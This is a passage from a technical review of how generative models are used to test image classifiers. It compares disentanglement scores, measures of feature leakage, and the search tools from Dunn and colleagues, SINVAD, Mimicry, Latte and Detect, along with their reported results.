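But a generator can have a perfect MIG even if changing one coordinate changes two features. Suppose that one coordinate has four values: 0 for a dark spot on the left, 1 for a bright spot on the left, 2 for a dark spot on the right and 3 for a bright spot on the right. The other coordinate has no effect. The MIG is 1 because the first coordinate determines both brightness and position, while the second contains no information about either. Yet changing the first coordinate from 1 to 2 both moves the spot and darkens it.

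The scores of Eastwood and Williams catch this case. They train a predictor, known as a probe, to work out each feature from the latent code, and record how important each coordinate is to each prediction. Call the importance of coordinate i for feature j Rᵢⱼ. The disentanglement of a coordinate depends on how its importance is spread over the K features:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

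(A term with Pᵢⱼ = 0 counts as 0.) Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters to one feature only, and 0 if it matters equally to all of them. The overall disentanglement D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance. Completeness asks the reverse question, whether each feature depends on a single coordinate. With L coordinates, and each column of R scaled to add up to 1, it is

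Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ,

averaged over the features. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe's predictions.

Here is an invented example with three coordinates and two features:

| Coordinate | Importance for eyebrows | Importance for glasses | Dᵢ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Coordinate A scores only 1 + 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.28, although an 80/20 split between two features sounds fairly clean. The weighted average is D = 0.50 · 0.28 + 0.45 · 0.50 + 0.05 · 1 ≈ 0.41. Completeness is 0.42 for eyebrows and 0.54 for glasses, or 0.48 on average.

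Disentanglement matters more than completeness for avoiding leakage. The four-valued coordinate above has a completeness of 1 but a disentanglement of 0. High disentanglement with low completeness is often harmless. For example, a teapot's viewing angle is hard to represent with one coordinate because 359 degrees is next to 0, and Eastwood and Williams saw codes that spread it over several coordinates resembling sines and cosines. If each of these coordinates affects only the angle, nothing leaks, though a tester who moves only one will miss some angles.

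*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, and there are as many coordinates as features, then each coordinate is a reversible function of exactly one feature. The proof requires that the probe ignore any coordinate with zero importance. Some importance measures violate this, because the importance of a coordinate that helps on some pictures and hurts on others can average to zero. Perfect informativeness alone does not guarantee that each coordinate depends on only one feature. For example, a linear probe can recover position and brightness perfectly from the rotated spot code, whose disentanglement is 0.

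Scores below 1 are hard to compare. On pictures of a teapot, Eastwood and Williams scored the same autoencoder's code at 0.67 for disentanglement with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees. A code also sometimes counts as disentangled under one score but not another, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of Locatello and colleagues' study.

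### What StyleSpace's 0.75 means

Wu and colleagues found a score of 0.75 for StyleGAN2's style channels, the best-known score for a generator of realistic pictures. The style channels scored higher than w and z, which is useful evidence that testers should work with them, but the score is easy to misread as meaning that the channels are 75% disentangled.

The scale depends on the number of features counted, which was 31 here. A channel that affects glasses and eyebrows equally scores 0 if those are the only two features on the list, but 1 − log₃₁ 2 = 0.80 if the list has 31. A channel whose importance is split evenly between n of 31 features scores 1 − log₃₁ n. A score of 0.75 therefore corresponds to an even split between about 2.4 features, the 0.54 for w to about 4.9 and the 0.31 for z to about 11. The 0.75 is an average, so some channels may score much higher and others much lower, but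 it is compatible with a typical channel that affects two features.

The score also depends on which images are used to measure it. To compare the style channels with the larger space that has a separate w for each layer, Wu and colleagues generated a second set of faces by combining random w codes. These faces looked less natural, and only 25 features were common enough to use. The same generator's style channels now scored 0.63, and the larger space scored 0.54.

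Finally, the result depends on the classifiers used to score the features. For each feature, the researchers kept only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest, so the result applies to clear cases. The classifiers had also learned correlations, so the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, and the grey hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman.

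Results for single features are more useful to a tester than the average. Wu and colleagues looked for a clean channel for each of 26 features and found at least one for 16 of them, including glasses, smiling and grey hair. They found none for the other ten. High cheekbones changed together with smiling, for example, and big lips with skin colour. They found no channel for youth, but they did find separate ones for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, which are all associated with age. A failed search does not prove that no clean channel exists. This search found none for arched or bushy eyebrows, but a different method, which looks for channels that affect only one region of the face, found a channel for each.

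### Features that occur together

Wu and colleagues attribute the ten failures to apparent correlations between those features and others in the training photographs. This is a problem for testing, because a generator trained on the same data as the network tends to mix up the features that the tester most needs to separate.

Träuble and colleagues use foot length and body height to explain why correlated features lead to entangled latent coordinates. A generator with an independent coordinate for each feature would produce tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large ones. Real datasets contain few tall people with tiny feet, so this generator fits them worse than one that mixes the two features. They proved that if the features are correlated and the latent coordinates are independent, a generator with a smooth code can match the data exactly only if its coordinates are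 entangled. Even when features are independent, the right axes fit unlabelled data no better than others, and correlation makes the wrong axes fit better.

One experiment used a version of Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, in which object size rose with viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, the autoencoders typically learned one coordinate that changed size and angle together along the trend, and another that changed them against the trend. A score for how entangled two features are was 0.38 for this pair, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. At the weakest correlation, the pair scored 0.13. On two other datasets, the gap was much smaller even at the strongest correlation (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16). Scores averaged over all the features did not reveal the problem, so a good overall score is weak evidence that the pair relevant to a test is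 disentangled.

For the castles and palaces, that pair is the building and the sky. If the generator's training photographs show castles under cloud and palaces in sunshine, its "sky" direction may also partly turn castles into palaces. The classifier's answer would then change because the building changed, but the tester would attribute it to the sky.

A small number of labels can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to find the two mixed coordinates and fit a linear formula that recovers the two features from them, much as in the spot example. This lowered the pair's score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear formula can fail for features without a natural order, such as colour, where a more flexible formula did better. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single feature worked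 even better, often giving perfect disentanglement scores however strong the correlation, but such pairs are the hardest data to get.

Encouragingly, an autoencoder trained on pictures in which size and angle were strongly correlated could still rebuild combinations of the two that never occurred in its training data. These pictures were simple, and both features had a natural order, so a photograph generator may do worse.

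Even with full labelling, the conflict remains if the training method requires independent codes. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) showed that independent parts of the latent space cannot encode correlated features. It proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. Roughly, among pictures with the same sky, the code for the sky should contain no information about the code for the building. The codes can then preserve the overall correlation between sky and building without mixing the two features.

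### Measuring the leakage

A disentanglement score describes a whole latent space, and probes compute it by prediction, without changing any latent code. But a tester needs to know how the features change when a seed moves a particular distance along a particular direction. The tester can find this out directly by moving many seeds that way and measuring every feature before and after.

Wu and colleagues designed a measure for this, called Attribute Dependency, and a tester can adapt it as follows. For each feature j, take a separate classifier with raw score lⱼ. Move direction i until the score for its intended feature has changed by a fixed amount, say one standard deviation. The leakage into any other feature j is then

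leakage(i → j) = average of |lⱼ(x′) − lⱼ(x)| / sd(lⱼ),

where x is the original picture, x′ is the moved one, and sd(lⱼ) is the standard deviation of the score over a large set of generated pictures. Dividing by it makes glasses and smiles comparable. Wu and colleagues used 3,000 faces and changes of up to one standard deviation, because larger moves produced unrealistic faces on which the classifiers gave odd results.

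Classifier scores vary even when nothing important has changed. As a control, the researchers regenerated each face from the same code with new noise, which altered only fine details of hair, skin and background. Leakage no larger than the control's may be only this variation.

The results fit in a table with one row for each direction. The figures here are invented:

| Direction | Eyebrows | Glasses | Smile | Lighting |
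|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (new noise only) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Channel 1, meant for eyebrows | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Channel 2, meant for eyebrows | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Channel 3, meant for smiling | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Channel 1 is unsuitable for testing a glasses detector because it changes the glasses, which the detector should respond to. Channel 2 is usable because the lighting it changes does not affect whether a face has glasses. If the detector fails, though, the tester has to vary the lighting by itself before attributing the failure to the eyebrows. For a smile detector, either channel could reveal a real fault. The acceptable level of leakage therefore depends on which feature leaks and what the network under test is for.

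The tester should look at the largest changes as well as the average. An average leakage of 0.45 might mean that all the frames fade a little or that one face in ten loses its glasses entirely, and the second is much worse for a glasses detector. Leakage may also differ between seeds and grow with step size, so the check should use the same kind of seeds and the same step size as the test.

The classifiers are the weak point of this method. A classifier that has learned to associate heavy eyebrows with glasses will indicate leakage where there is none, and one that cannot detect thin frames will miss it. Wu and colleagues relied on changes in the classifier's raw score because its yes-or-no answers were so unreliable, and found that the score changes matched visible changes better. People can also check a random sample of pairs. If they find no change in the glasses in 50 pairs, the true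 rate of visible changes could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs with no change.

The table also has columns only for features that somebody thought of, a limitation that latent directions were supposed to overcome. It helps to ask people an open question, such as "What is different between these two pictures?", before showing them a list. For faces, a recognition network can provide a broader check. Wu and colleagues used one to measure how far each edit moved a face from the original person's identity. A large distance shows that something else has changed, but not what.

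### What published test methods assume

Test methods vary widely in how much they need each latent direction to change only one feature. The search by Dunn and colleagues through BigGAN's activations builds on earlier findings that a generator's neurons encode meaningful features. It does not need those features to be separate, since it changes many at once, and the researchers' checks did not address separation. In an earlier study, people judged that about 80% of the tests kept the seed's label. For the faults they had planted, the researchers also inspected the tests by eye to see whether the relevant feature had changed, for instance whether the sky had become cloudier. This inspection does not show what else changed.

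Input distribution coverage, the method of Dola and colleagues, measures how many combinations of latent values a set of tests covers. They chose their autoencoders partly for disentanglement, and trained one with a penalty on dependence between coordinates, but they acknowledge that complete independence is rarely achievable. Coverage can be calculated without knowing which coordinate controls which feature. If the coordinates mix features, the calculation still gives a percentage, but nobody can translate it into a statement such as "the tests cover bright spots on the left".

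Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) present the tool Latte in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. Latte uses an autoencoder whose latent codes come from a learned list of entries, and it moves a seed's code part of the way towards the code of a picture from another class. They describe this latent space as "compact" and "disentangled". Compactness is no evidence of disentanglement, because an encoder can compress pictures well and still mix their features, as the rotated spot code does. Latte can find failures even if its latent space is not disentangled. They also measure how far each test has drifted from its seed, but a total distance doesn't show which features changed.

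| Method | Assumption about the latent space | Supporting evidence | What mixed features would spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | Neurons encode meaningful features | Earlier research; human checks of labels and of planted features | Naming the cause of a failure |
| Dola and colleagues | Coordinates are largely independent | Training methods that encourage it; a visual example on dSprites | Reading the coverage figure in terms of features |
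| Latte | The code is compact and disentangled | Reasoning about the encoder; distance from the seed as a check on overall drift | Naming the cause of a failure |
| Detect | Each style channel controls one feature, with small side effects | StyleSpace's 0.75 | The verdict that a particular feature is spurious |

Leakage is a bigger problem for Detect than for the other methods, because Detect makes claims about particular features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its latent space cannot be perfectly disentangled, and they have a cautious rule for changes that mix relevant and irrelevant features. But the 0.75 they cite is an average for one face generator, and they also test networks on dogs and cars, using generators they fine-tuned. Detect already produces a picture before and after each change, so measuring leakage in the few channels found to influence the network would mostly require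 running more classifiers on those pictures.

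## Searching all learned features for a failure

A search for failures can change anything the generator has learned to vary, and it ends when the network under test gives a wrong answer. The hard part is working out what caused the failure.

### Following the gradient through BigGAN

In the search that Dunn and colleagues run through BigGAN's activations, the seed is a picture g(z, y), generated from random numbers z and a label y, such as "palace", which serves as its correct label. If gᵢ is layer i and o is the output of the layer before it, the search adds an adjustment pᵢ:

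g′ᵢ(o) = gᵢ(o) + pᵢ.

Running the adjusted layers in order gives the perturbation function:

t(g(z, y), p) = g′₁₈(… g′₂(g′₁(z, y)) …).

The search can adjust only the first six of the 18 layers. The later layers then render details that fit those changes. For example, if an early adjustment moves a dog, the later layers render its fur in the new place.

The similarity constraint limits the total size of the adjustments. With all of them in one long list p̄, the constraint d(p) holds if

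‖p̄‖₂ < ε.

This is the ℓ₂ norm that pixel testers use, here applied inside the generator.

The search also needs to know how close the network is to the wrong answer. Write x for the changed picture, fₖ(x) for the network's confidence in label k, and s for a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "castle". The loss is

L(p) = max over k ≠ s of fₖ(x) − fₛ(x) + c,

where c is a margin. The search succeeds when L falls below zero, which means that the network's confidence in s exceeds its confidence in every other label by more than c. Suppose that c is 0.3. A picture with a confidence of 0.7 for "castle" and 0.2 for "palace" has a loss of −0.2, so it counts. A picture with 0.5 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.2 and does not count, although the network already labels it a castle.

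Each step of the search lowers this loss slightly. Determining how to change the adjustments requires access to the internals of both the generator and the network under test.

Dunn and colleagues found that they did not have to enforce ε, because the adjustments grew slowly enough that they were still small when the network failed. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method, used an explicit limit. The limit started at 1, and after each step the search multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1, so it was about 16 after 50 steps and about 80 after 100. Raising the limit more slowly produces smaller changes but takes longer.

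### How often the label survived

The search does not check whether a changed picture keeps the seed's label, so the 2020 study asked people. Five judges looked at each seed, and the researchers discarded it if a majority did not see the intended class. The judges who had accepted the seed then voted on the changed picture. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, the search found a change that fooled the network and kept the label for over 80% of the accepted seeds.

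This is the source of the 80% that Dunn and colleagues cite for their 2021 tests. But that figure comes from searches that could adjust all 18 layers. The 2021 tests adjusted only the first six, where changes are coarser, so the share of labels that survived could be different.

The seeds need checking too. On average, the judges in 2020 rejected 53 of 192 seeds, or 28%, even though the network under test had given each one the intended label. The judges may have rejected some seeds because they didn't know the class, such as the redshank, a wading bird, and they could also answer that a picture was unclear. Still, the label given to BigGAN is a much weaker oracle than the label on a photograph, and a tester without judges would keep the bad seeds.

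### Finding planted faults

To test whether the search could expose known faults, Dunn and colleagues trained eight classifiers to tell two classes apart by an irrelevant feature. For each, they picked several hundred ImageNet pictures by hand and mislabelled some on purpose. For instance, they labelled a castle under a clear sky as a "palace".

They then generated 200 tests per classifier, half starting from each class and targeting the other. A test counted as detecting the fault if the feature visibly changed in the direction expected from the fault.

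| Planted rule | Detected, starting from the first class | Detected, starting from the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
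| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |

The search did best on features that cover much of the picture, such as its colours or the sky, and worst on the direction an object points.

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low rates. The network may have learned a different cue that happened to occur with the intended one. A network meant to use the slope of a screwdriver might instead use whether one corner of the picture is empty. Their held-out photographs could not rule this out, because such a cue would produce much the same scores. Or the generator may be bad at drawing the change, as with BigGAN, which rarely produces lemons with leaves.

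If the network uses another cue, the tests may be revealing its real fault, and only the researchers' description of it is wrong. But if the generator cannot draw the change, the network has the fault and the tests miss it. The experiment does not show which explanation applies to the mugs and pens.

Dunn and colleagues compare their rates with 0%, the rate for methods that cannot change such features. A stricter comparison would be with a network that lacks the fault, because any search that turns palaces into castles may also darken some skies, particularly if castles appear under cloud more often than palaces do in BigGAN's training photographs. The rates of 67% to 94% for the sky and the colours are probably too high to be incidental, but the 15% rate for the mug handles could be.

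The researchers also knew what to look for. Someone who didn't would have to notice the pattern in 200 pairs of pictures. That seems feasible when two-thirds of the skies turn cloudy, but not when 9% of the pens change their slope.

### Whether these faults differ from pixel faults

Dunn and colleagues measured the pixel distance between each seed and its test for 1,000 seeds. Every test lay beyond the usual limits under both the ℓ₂ and the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel method that stays within those limits could have produced it. One weakness in a network could still cause it to fail both types of test, so the distances don't show that the two types find different faults.

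To check, they generated tests against two ordinary classifiers, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet50, then ran them on two networks that adversarial training had made more robust to pixel changes. If both types of test exposed the same fault, adversarial training should help equally with both. The table shows the share of tests that the pixel-robust networks labelled correctly.

| Tests made against | Pixel-robust network | Pixel tests | Feature tests |
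|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Trained on ℓ₂ changes | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Trained on ℓ∞ changes | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Trained on ℓ₂ changes | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | Trained on ℓ∞ changes | 32% | 22% |

The 2020 study reports ordinary ImageNet accuracies of 57.9% and 55.5% for pixel-robust networks from the same two sources. The pixel-robust networks were therefore about as accurate on EfficientNet's pixel tests as on normal photographs, and about half as accurate on its feature tests.

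Part of that gap may not come from faults. If a fifth of the feature tests no longer showed the seed's class, a network that got 58% of the others right would score about 46%. Poor seeds would lower the score further, and there is no figure for the robust networks' accuracy on the unchanged seeds. The feature tests also involve much larger changes, which may make them harder. In the ResNet50 tests, the gap between the two types shrinks to about ten points. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these tests transfer more readily because the robust networks have the same design, which would mean that transfer depends on more than the type of fault.

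The 2020 study provides stronger evidence. It searched the robust networks directly and recorded the average size of the adjustments needed to produce a chosen wrong label. A smaller average means a less robust network.

| Network under test | Adjusting BigGAN's first six layers | Adjusting its last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-robust, trained on ℓ₂ changes | 33 | 141 |
| Pixel-robust, trained on ℓ∞ changes | 29 | 102 |
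| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50 | 89 | 7.4 |

The pixel-robust networks withstood much larger changes to fine detail than the other networks did, but when the search altered shapes and layout, changes about a third as large were enough to fool them. Their lower accuracy might explain why they were easier to fool with changes to shapes and layout, but it cannot explain why they were harder to fool with changes to fine detail. Because the ranking reverses between the columns, robustness is not a single quality that a network has more or less of.

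The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the search does not find the smallest possible change. A search over all 18 layers can make any change that a search over the middle six can, so it should never require a larger one. For EfficientNet, however, the average change was 36 with all 18 layers and 22 with the middle six. Errors of this size are unlikely to have produced the reversal.

The faults therefore differ in at least one way, because training against pixel changes does not remove the sensitivity to coarse features, and on ImageNet it made that sensitivity worse. Dunn and colleagues think that the robust networks learned to ignore fine texture and so depend more on coarse features, including irrelevant ones. On the much simpler MNIST digits, pixel training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

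### Failures that nobody could name

The planted faults were easy to describe because the researchers had chosen them. Dunn and colleagues also ran the search on EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time, without planting any faults. They found at least 200 failing tests for every pair of classes, but could not summarize them with a description like "the network uses the sky instead of the building".

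They attribute this to the network's use of features that have no meaning to people. Training reinforces whatever features separate the classes. For example, a network can learn to tell lions from sunflowers without recognising legs, which may be out of the picture, if the texture of fur works better. The most useful features could be pixel patterns that nobody has a word for.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the search itself also makes causes hard to name. In one example from the 2020 study, adjustments at all layers changed a picture of a volcano so that the network labelled it a goldfish. The sky had darkened, lava was erupting, a rocky outcrop had appeared in the foreground, the volcano's slope was flatter, and the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud had changed. Each change is easy to describe, but the two pictures don't show which one changed the label, or whether it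 took several together. Failing to name the cause is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on features that can't be named.

### Random changes in an autoencoder

Other searches do without the gradient and need only the network's output. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, proposed one that works in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. SINVAD encodes a real test picture i₀ and makes many copies of its code, each with random noise added. It decodes them, runs the network under test on the results, and scores each picture i as follows:

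f(i) = ∞ if the network's label has not changed,

f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise,

where E is the encoder. A lower score is better, so the search favours pictures that get a new label while their codes stay close to the seed's. A genetic algorithm then breeds the next generation. It joins the first part of one good code to the last part of another, adds a little more noise, and repeats. A later version also resets some coordinates to the seed's values, which keeps unnecessary changes down.

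The resulting pictures lie close to the border between two classes. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) measured the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities. On MNIST, this gap averaged 0.06 for SINVAD's pictures and 0.996 for ordinary test pictures. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the figures were 0.04 and 0.20.

About 300 people per dataset also rated how much handwritten digits and letters resembled each of two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. For each seed, they saw the real picture, SINVAD's version, and versions from two pixel methods. SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters.

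Kang and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the search moves through pictures that make sense to people instead of exploiting invisible noise. But it is a drawback when testing an invariance. If people cannot tell whether a picture shows a 4 or a 9, the seed's label is no longer a reliable oracle, so a network that changes its answer has not clearly made a mistake.

SINVAD is better at showing which classes a network confuses. The tester chooses a target class and counts how often the search can reach it from seeds of another class. Kang and colleagues checked this by swapping a growing share of the training labels between pairs of classes that networks rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1. For shares up to 10%, the correlation between the share swapped and the search's success rate on MNIST was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. On the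 small ImageNet pictures, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. A tester could learn early on that the network has a problem with 0s and 1s, but not which feature of the digits is responsible.

In the 2020 version, Kang and colleagues tried to get closer to causes by looking for pictures on which two networks disagree. They suggested that if many of these pictures had grey backgrounds, the tester might infer that one network has trouble with grey backgrounds. That inference would require knowing how often the autoencoder produces grey backgrounds in general. Kang and colleagues called their results far from conclusive.

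### Mixing in features of another class

Random changes become less effective as pictures get more complicated. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, addressed this with Mimicry, which uses a StyleGAN that accepts class labels. Mimicry generates a seed with code w₀ and looks up the network's second guess. If the network labels the seed a 5 and its next most likely answer is 6, Mimicry generates a 6 with code w_g and mixes the two:

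w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g.

There is a separate weight κ for each layer, so the new picture can take its shape mostly from the 5 and its stroke texture mostly from the 6. An evolutionary algorithm starts from random weights and looks for those that bring the network closest to a tie. If a is its confidence in the seed's class and b its confidence in the rival, the algorithm minimises

|a − b| / (a + b).

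Confidences of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. A second objective rewards weights that differ from those already tried. The rival class may change during the search if another border is nearer.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on five datasets, allowing each tool up to 15,000 runs of the network per test. Mimicry got closer to a tie on all five, although the difference on MNIST could be due to chance. They also counted tests in which the seed's class was no longer among the network's top two answers, because such tests give no information about that class's border. This happened in 1% of SINVAD's tests on MNIST, 30% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ten ImageNet classes, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% of Mimicry's.

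A near tie between labels is not necessarily a failure. Mimicry's tests can fall on either side of the decision boundary, and some keep the seed's label. When the label does change, the change may be correct, because an image mixed with more and more of the shape of a 6 eventually becomes a 6.

Merabishvili and colleagues tried simpler searches with the same kind of generator. One uses a single mixing weight and finds the smallest mixture that changes the network's label. Another does no mixing and instead lowers the truncation setting ψ until the label changes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, lowering ψ produced 25 tests that people accepted from 93 seeds, whereas mixing without truncation produced 23 from 431. The advantage was much smaller on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although ψ is a single setting, lowering it moves every feature towards the average at once, so the change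 in label cannot be traced to a particular feature.

### One step towards many other pictures

Latte, which Duan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, drops the step-by-step search. Its move towards a picture from another class, called an anchor, is a single step:

z_test = z_seed + (E/10) · (z_anchor − z_seed).

The exploration degree E is 3 by default, so the new code lies 30% of the way to the anchor. Latte replaces each part of this code with the nearest entry in the autoencoder's learned list, decodes the result, and runs the network on it. It repeats this with thousands of anchors. Because no step depends on the network's earlier outputs, Latte can process the pictures in large batches. Generating and running 10,000 tests on ImageNet took about 51 to 54 seconds, compared with roughly 70 for SINVAD and 200 for Mimicry.

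Duan and colleagues ran the three tools from the same 100 seeds with the same budget. A test counted as a failure if the network labeled it differently from its seed. They measured drift as the distance between the representations of the seed and the test in DINOv2, a separate vision network.

| | SINVAD | Mimicry | Latte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, LeNet-4 on MNIST | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| Failures, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
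| Failures, ResNet50 on ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| Average drift, MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Average drift, CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Average drift, ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

Latte found at least one failure for every seed, while SINVAD found one for only 29% to 44% of them. The tools rank in the same order on all six networks that Duan and colleagues tested, but the failure counts are hard to interpret. The paper describes the budget both as 10,000 tests per seed and as 10,000 in total, so the failure rate on MNIST could be about 30% or about 0.3%. The main comparison lists 2,875 failures for LeNet-5, another MNIST network, at the default setting, but an experiment on that setting reports over 4,300.

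As E rose from 1 to 5, the number of failures grew and then levelled off, while drift kept growing. More failures are not necessarily better, because even a perfect classifier would change its answer more often as E rises, since a picture that moves far enough towards a 9 becomes a 9. Duan and colleagues accept that a changed answer does not prove an error, and treat it as a sign of an unstable decision. They chose E = 3 as a compromise between more failures and less drift, but low average drift does not guarantee that a particular picture kept its label.

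Some failures may also come from the autoencoder. Latte compares the network's output on a decoded picture with its output on the original seed. If encoding and decoding the seed would change the output on their own, Latte still attributes the change to the step towards the anchor.

Latte has a second oracle that avoids part of the label problem. It runs two networks on the same picture and counts a failure if they disagree. If the picture has one correct label, at least one of the networks must be wrong, whether or not the seed's label still applies. In 10,000 MNIST tests, the networks disagreed 2,756 times with pictures from Latte and 264 times with pictures from SINVAD. This oracle cannot detect a fault that leads both networks to the same wrong answer, which is a real possibility if they learned from the same photographs.

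### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose a classifier relies on the sky to tell castles from palaces. Latte starts with an image of a castle under cloud and takes a step towards a palace in sunshine. The sky becomes slightly clearer and the towers slightly less like a castle's. If the classifier's output changes to "palace", the cause may be the sky, which would be a fault, or the towers, which would be reasonable. Mimicry has the same problem, because the image it mixes in differs from the seed in both relevant and irrelevant features.

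The BigGAN search makes whatever small adjustments raise the network's confidence in "palace", without targeting a particular picture of a palace. If the sky strongly influences that confidence, many tests should show a changed sky, which makes this the most informative of these searches about a spurious feature. But the building also influences any reasonable classifier, so the search may change the building too, and only the small size of the adjustments limits how much.

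| Search | Clue to the cause of a failure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues, in BigGAN | Changes that recur in many tests between the same two classes | Which of several simultaneous changes mattered |
| SINVAD | The pair of classes that the network confuses | Which feature mattered, and whether the picture still has one correct label |
| Mimicry | The layers that took most from the other picture, which separate shape from colour roughly | Whether the network reacted to the other class or to something irrelevant |
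| Latte | The anchors that cause failures | The same, and whether decoding alone changed the answer |

A tester could learn more from some of these clues. Latte tries many anchors per seed, so the tester could sort the palace anchors by their skies. If sunny palaces caused failures and cloudy ones did not, the sky would be a likely cause. With BigGAN, the tester could set the adjustments back to zero one layer at a time and see when the correct answer returns. This would narrow the cause down to a layer, but a layer still holds many features. To find out whether the sky alone can change the answer, the tester has to change the sky and leave the building as it was.

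## Changing one feature at a time and deciding what should follow

Detect, which Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, uses StyleGAN2 to change one style channel while keeping the others fixed, and records how the network under test responds. If the output changes a lot, Detect decides whether it should have changed. Most of the detailed results are for classifiers that predict whether the person in a picture is wearing glasses.

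### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

Detect uses the definitions of irrelevant and spurious features given at the start. A feature is task-irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the correct label, and spurious if it is irrelevant but changing it moves the network's score by more than τ for at least one pair of inputs. Detect also defines a feature as task-relevant if changing it alone changes the correct label for at least one pair.

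One pair of inputs that differ only in a single feature can prove that the feature is relevant. Testing can't prove that it is irrelevant, however many pairs are tested, because that is a claim about every possible pair. To call a feature spurious, a tester has to see the network react to it once and also claim that it is irrelevant.

When people can name a feature, they can often easily say what should follow from changing it. They know without looking at pictures that thicker eyebrows don't put glasses on a face. But Detect changes a channel, so somebody has to check whether that channel changes only the eyebrows.

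Relevant and irrelevant features need different tests, and the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) already describes metamorphic tests of both kinds. Detect checks that the output stays stable when an irrelevant feature changes, and for a relevant feature it searches for the point at which the network's prediction changes.

### From a random face to a flagged channel

Detect starts by generating a random face and running the network under test on it. The glasses classifiers produce a single score, positive for glasses and negative for no glasses. Detect then calculates how strongly each style channel c affects that score:

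α_c = ∂F(G(s)) / ∂s_c,

where s is the list of style channels, G is the generator and F is the network under test. Such gradients are noisy, so the preferred version, SmoothGrad, averages them over ten slightly altered copies of s.

In a trial on 50 faces, changing the channels that SmoothGrad selected lowered the network's confidence by 0.58 points on average, compared with 0.51 for the plain gradient and 0.06 for the third method, which changes each channel slightly in turn and uses only the network's output. A tester without access to the network's internals therefore gets a much worse shortlist of channels, which also takes longer to produce.

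Detect keeps the 15 most sensitive channels from each of the coarse and middle layers and the top five from each of the fine ones. It changes each one separately by

δ = −ε · sign(α_c) · sign(F(x)).

Chen and colleagues set the step size ε to 10 to change the picture visibly without spoiling it. The signs ensure that the step pushes the score towards zero. Suppose a face without glasses has a score of −3, and raising the channel raises the score. Then α_c is positive and F(x) is negative, so δ is +10. The score rises towards zero, and the network becomes less confident that there are no glasses. For a network with many classes, Detect drops the last factor and lowers the score of the class in question.

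If the network's confidence falls far enough, the channel counts as influential on that face. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, then checks whether the change added or removed glasses. Influential channels that did neither are classed as spurious, and those that did either are classed as relevant. Detect puts the relevant channels through a second round, adjusting the step by hill climbing, a search by small improvements, until the picture is close to the point where the network's prediction changes. The vision-language model then gives these pictures new labels, because the seed's label may no longer apply.

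All of this depends on the generator having channels for the features the network uses. Ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't involve the classifier, so it may not produce those channels. *Explaining in Style* (2021), an earlier method for finding style channels that change a classifier's output, therefore trained the generator together with the classifier. This proved crucial where the answer depends on fine details, as in photographs of the retina. Detect uses ordinarily trained generators and would miss a dependence on a detail that no channel controls.

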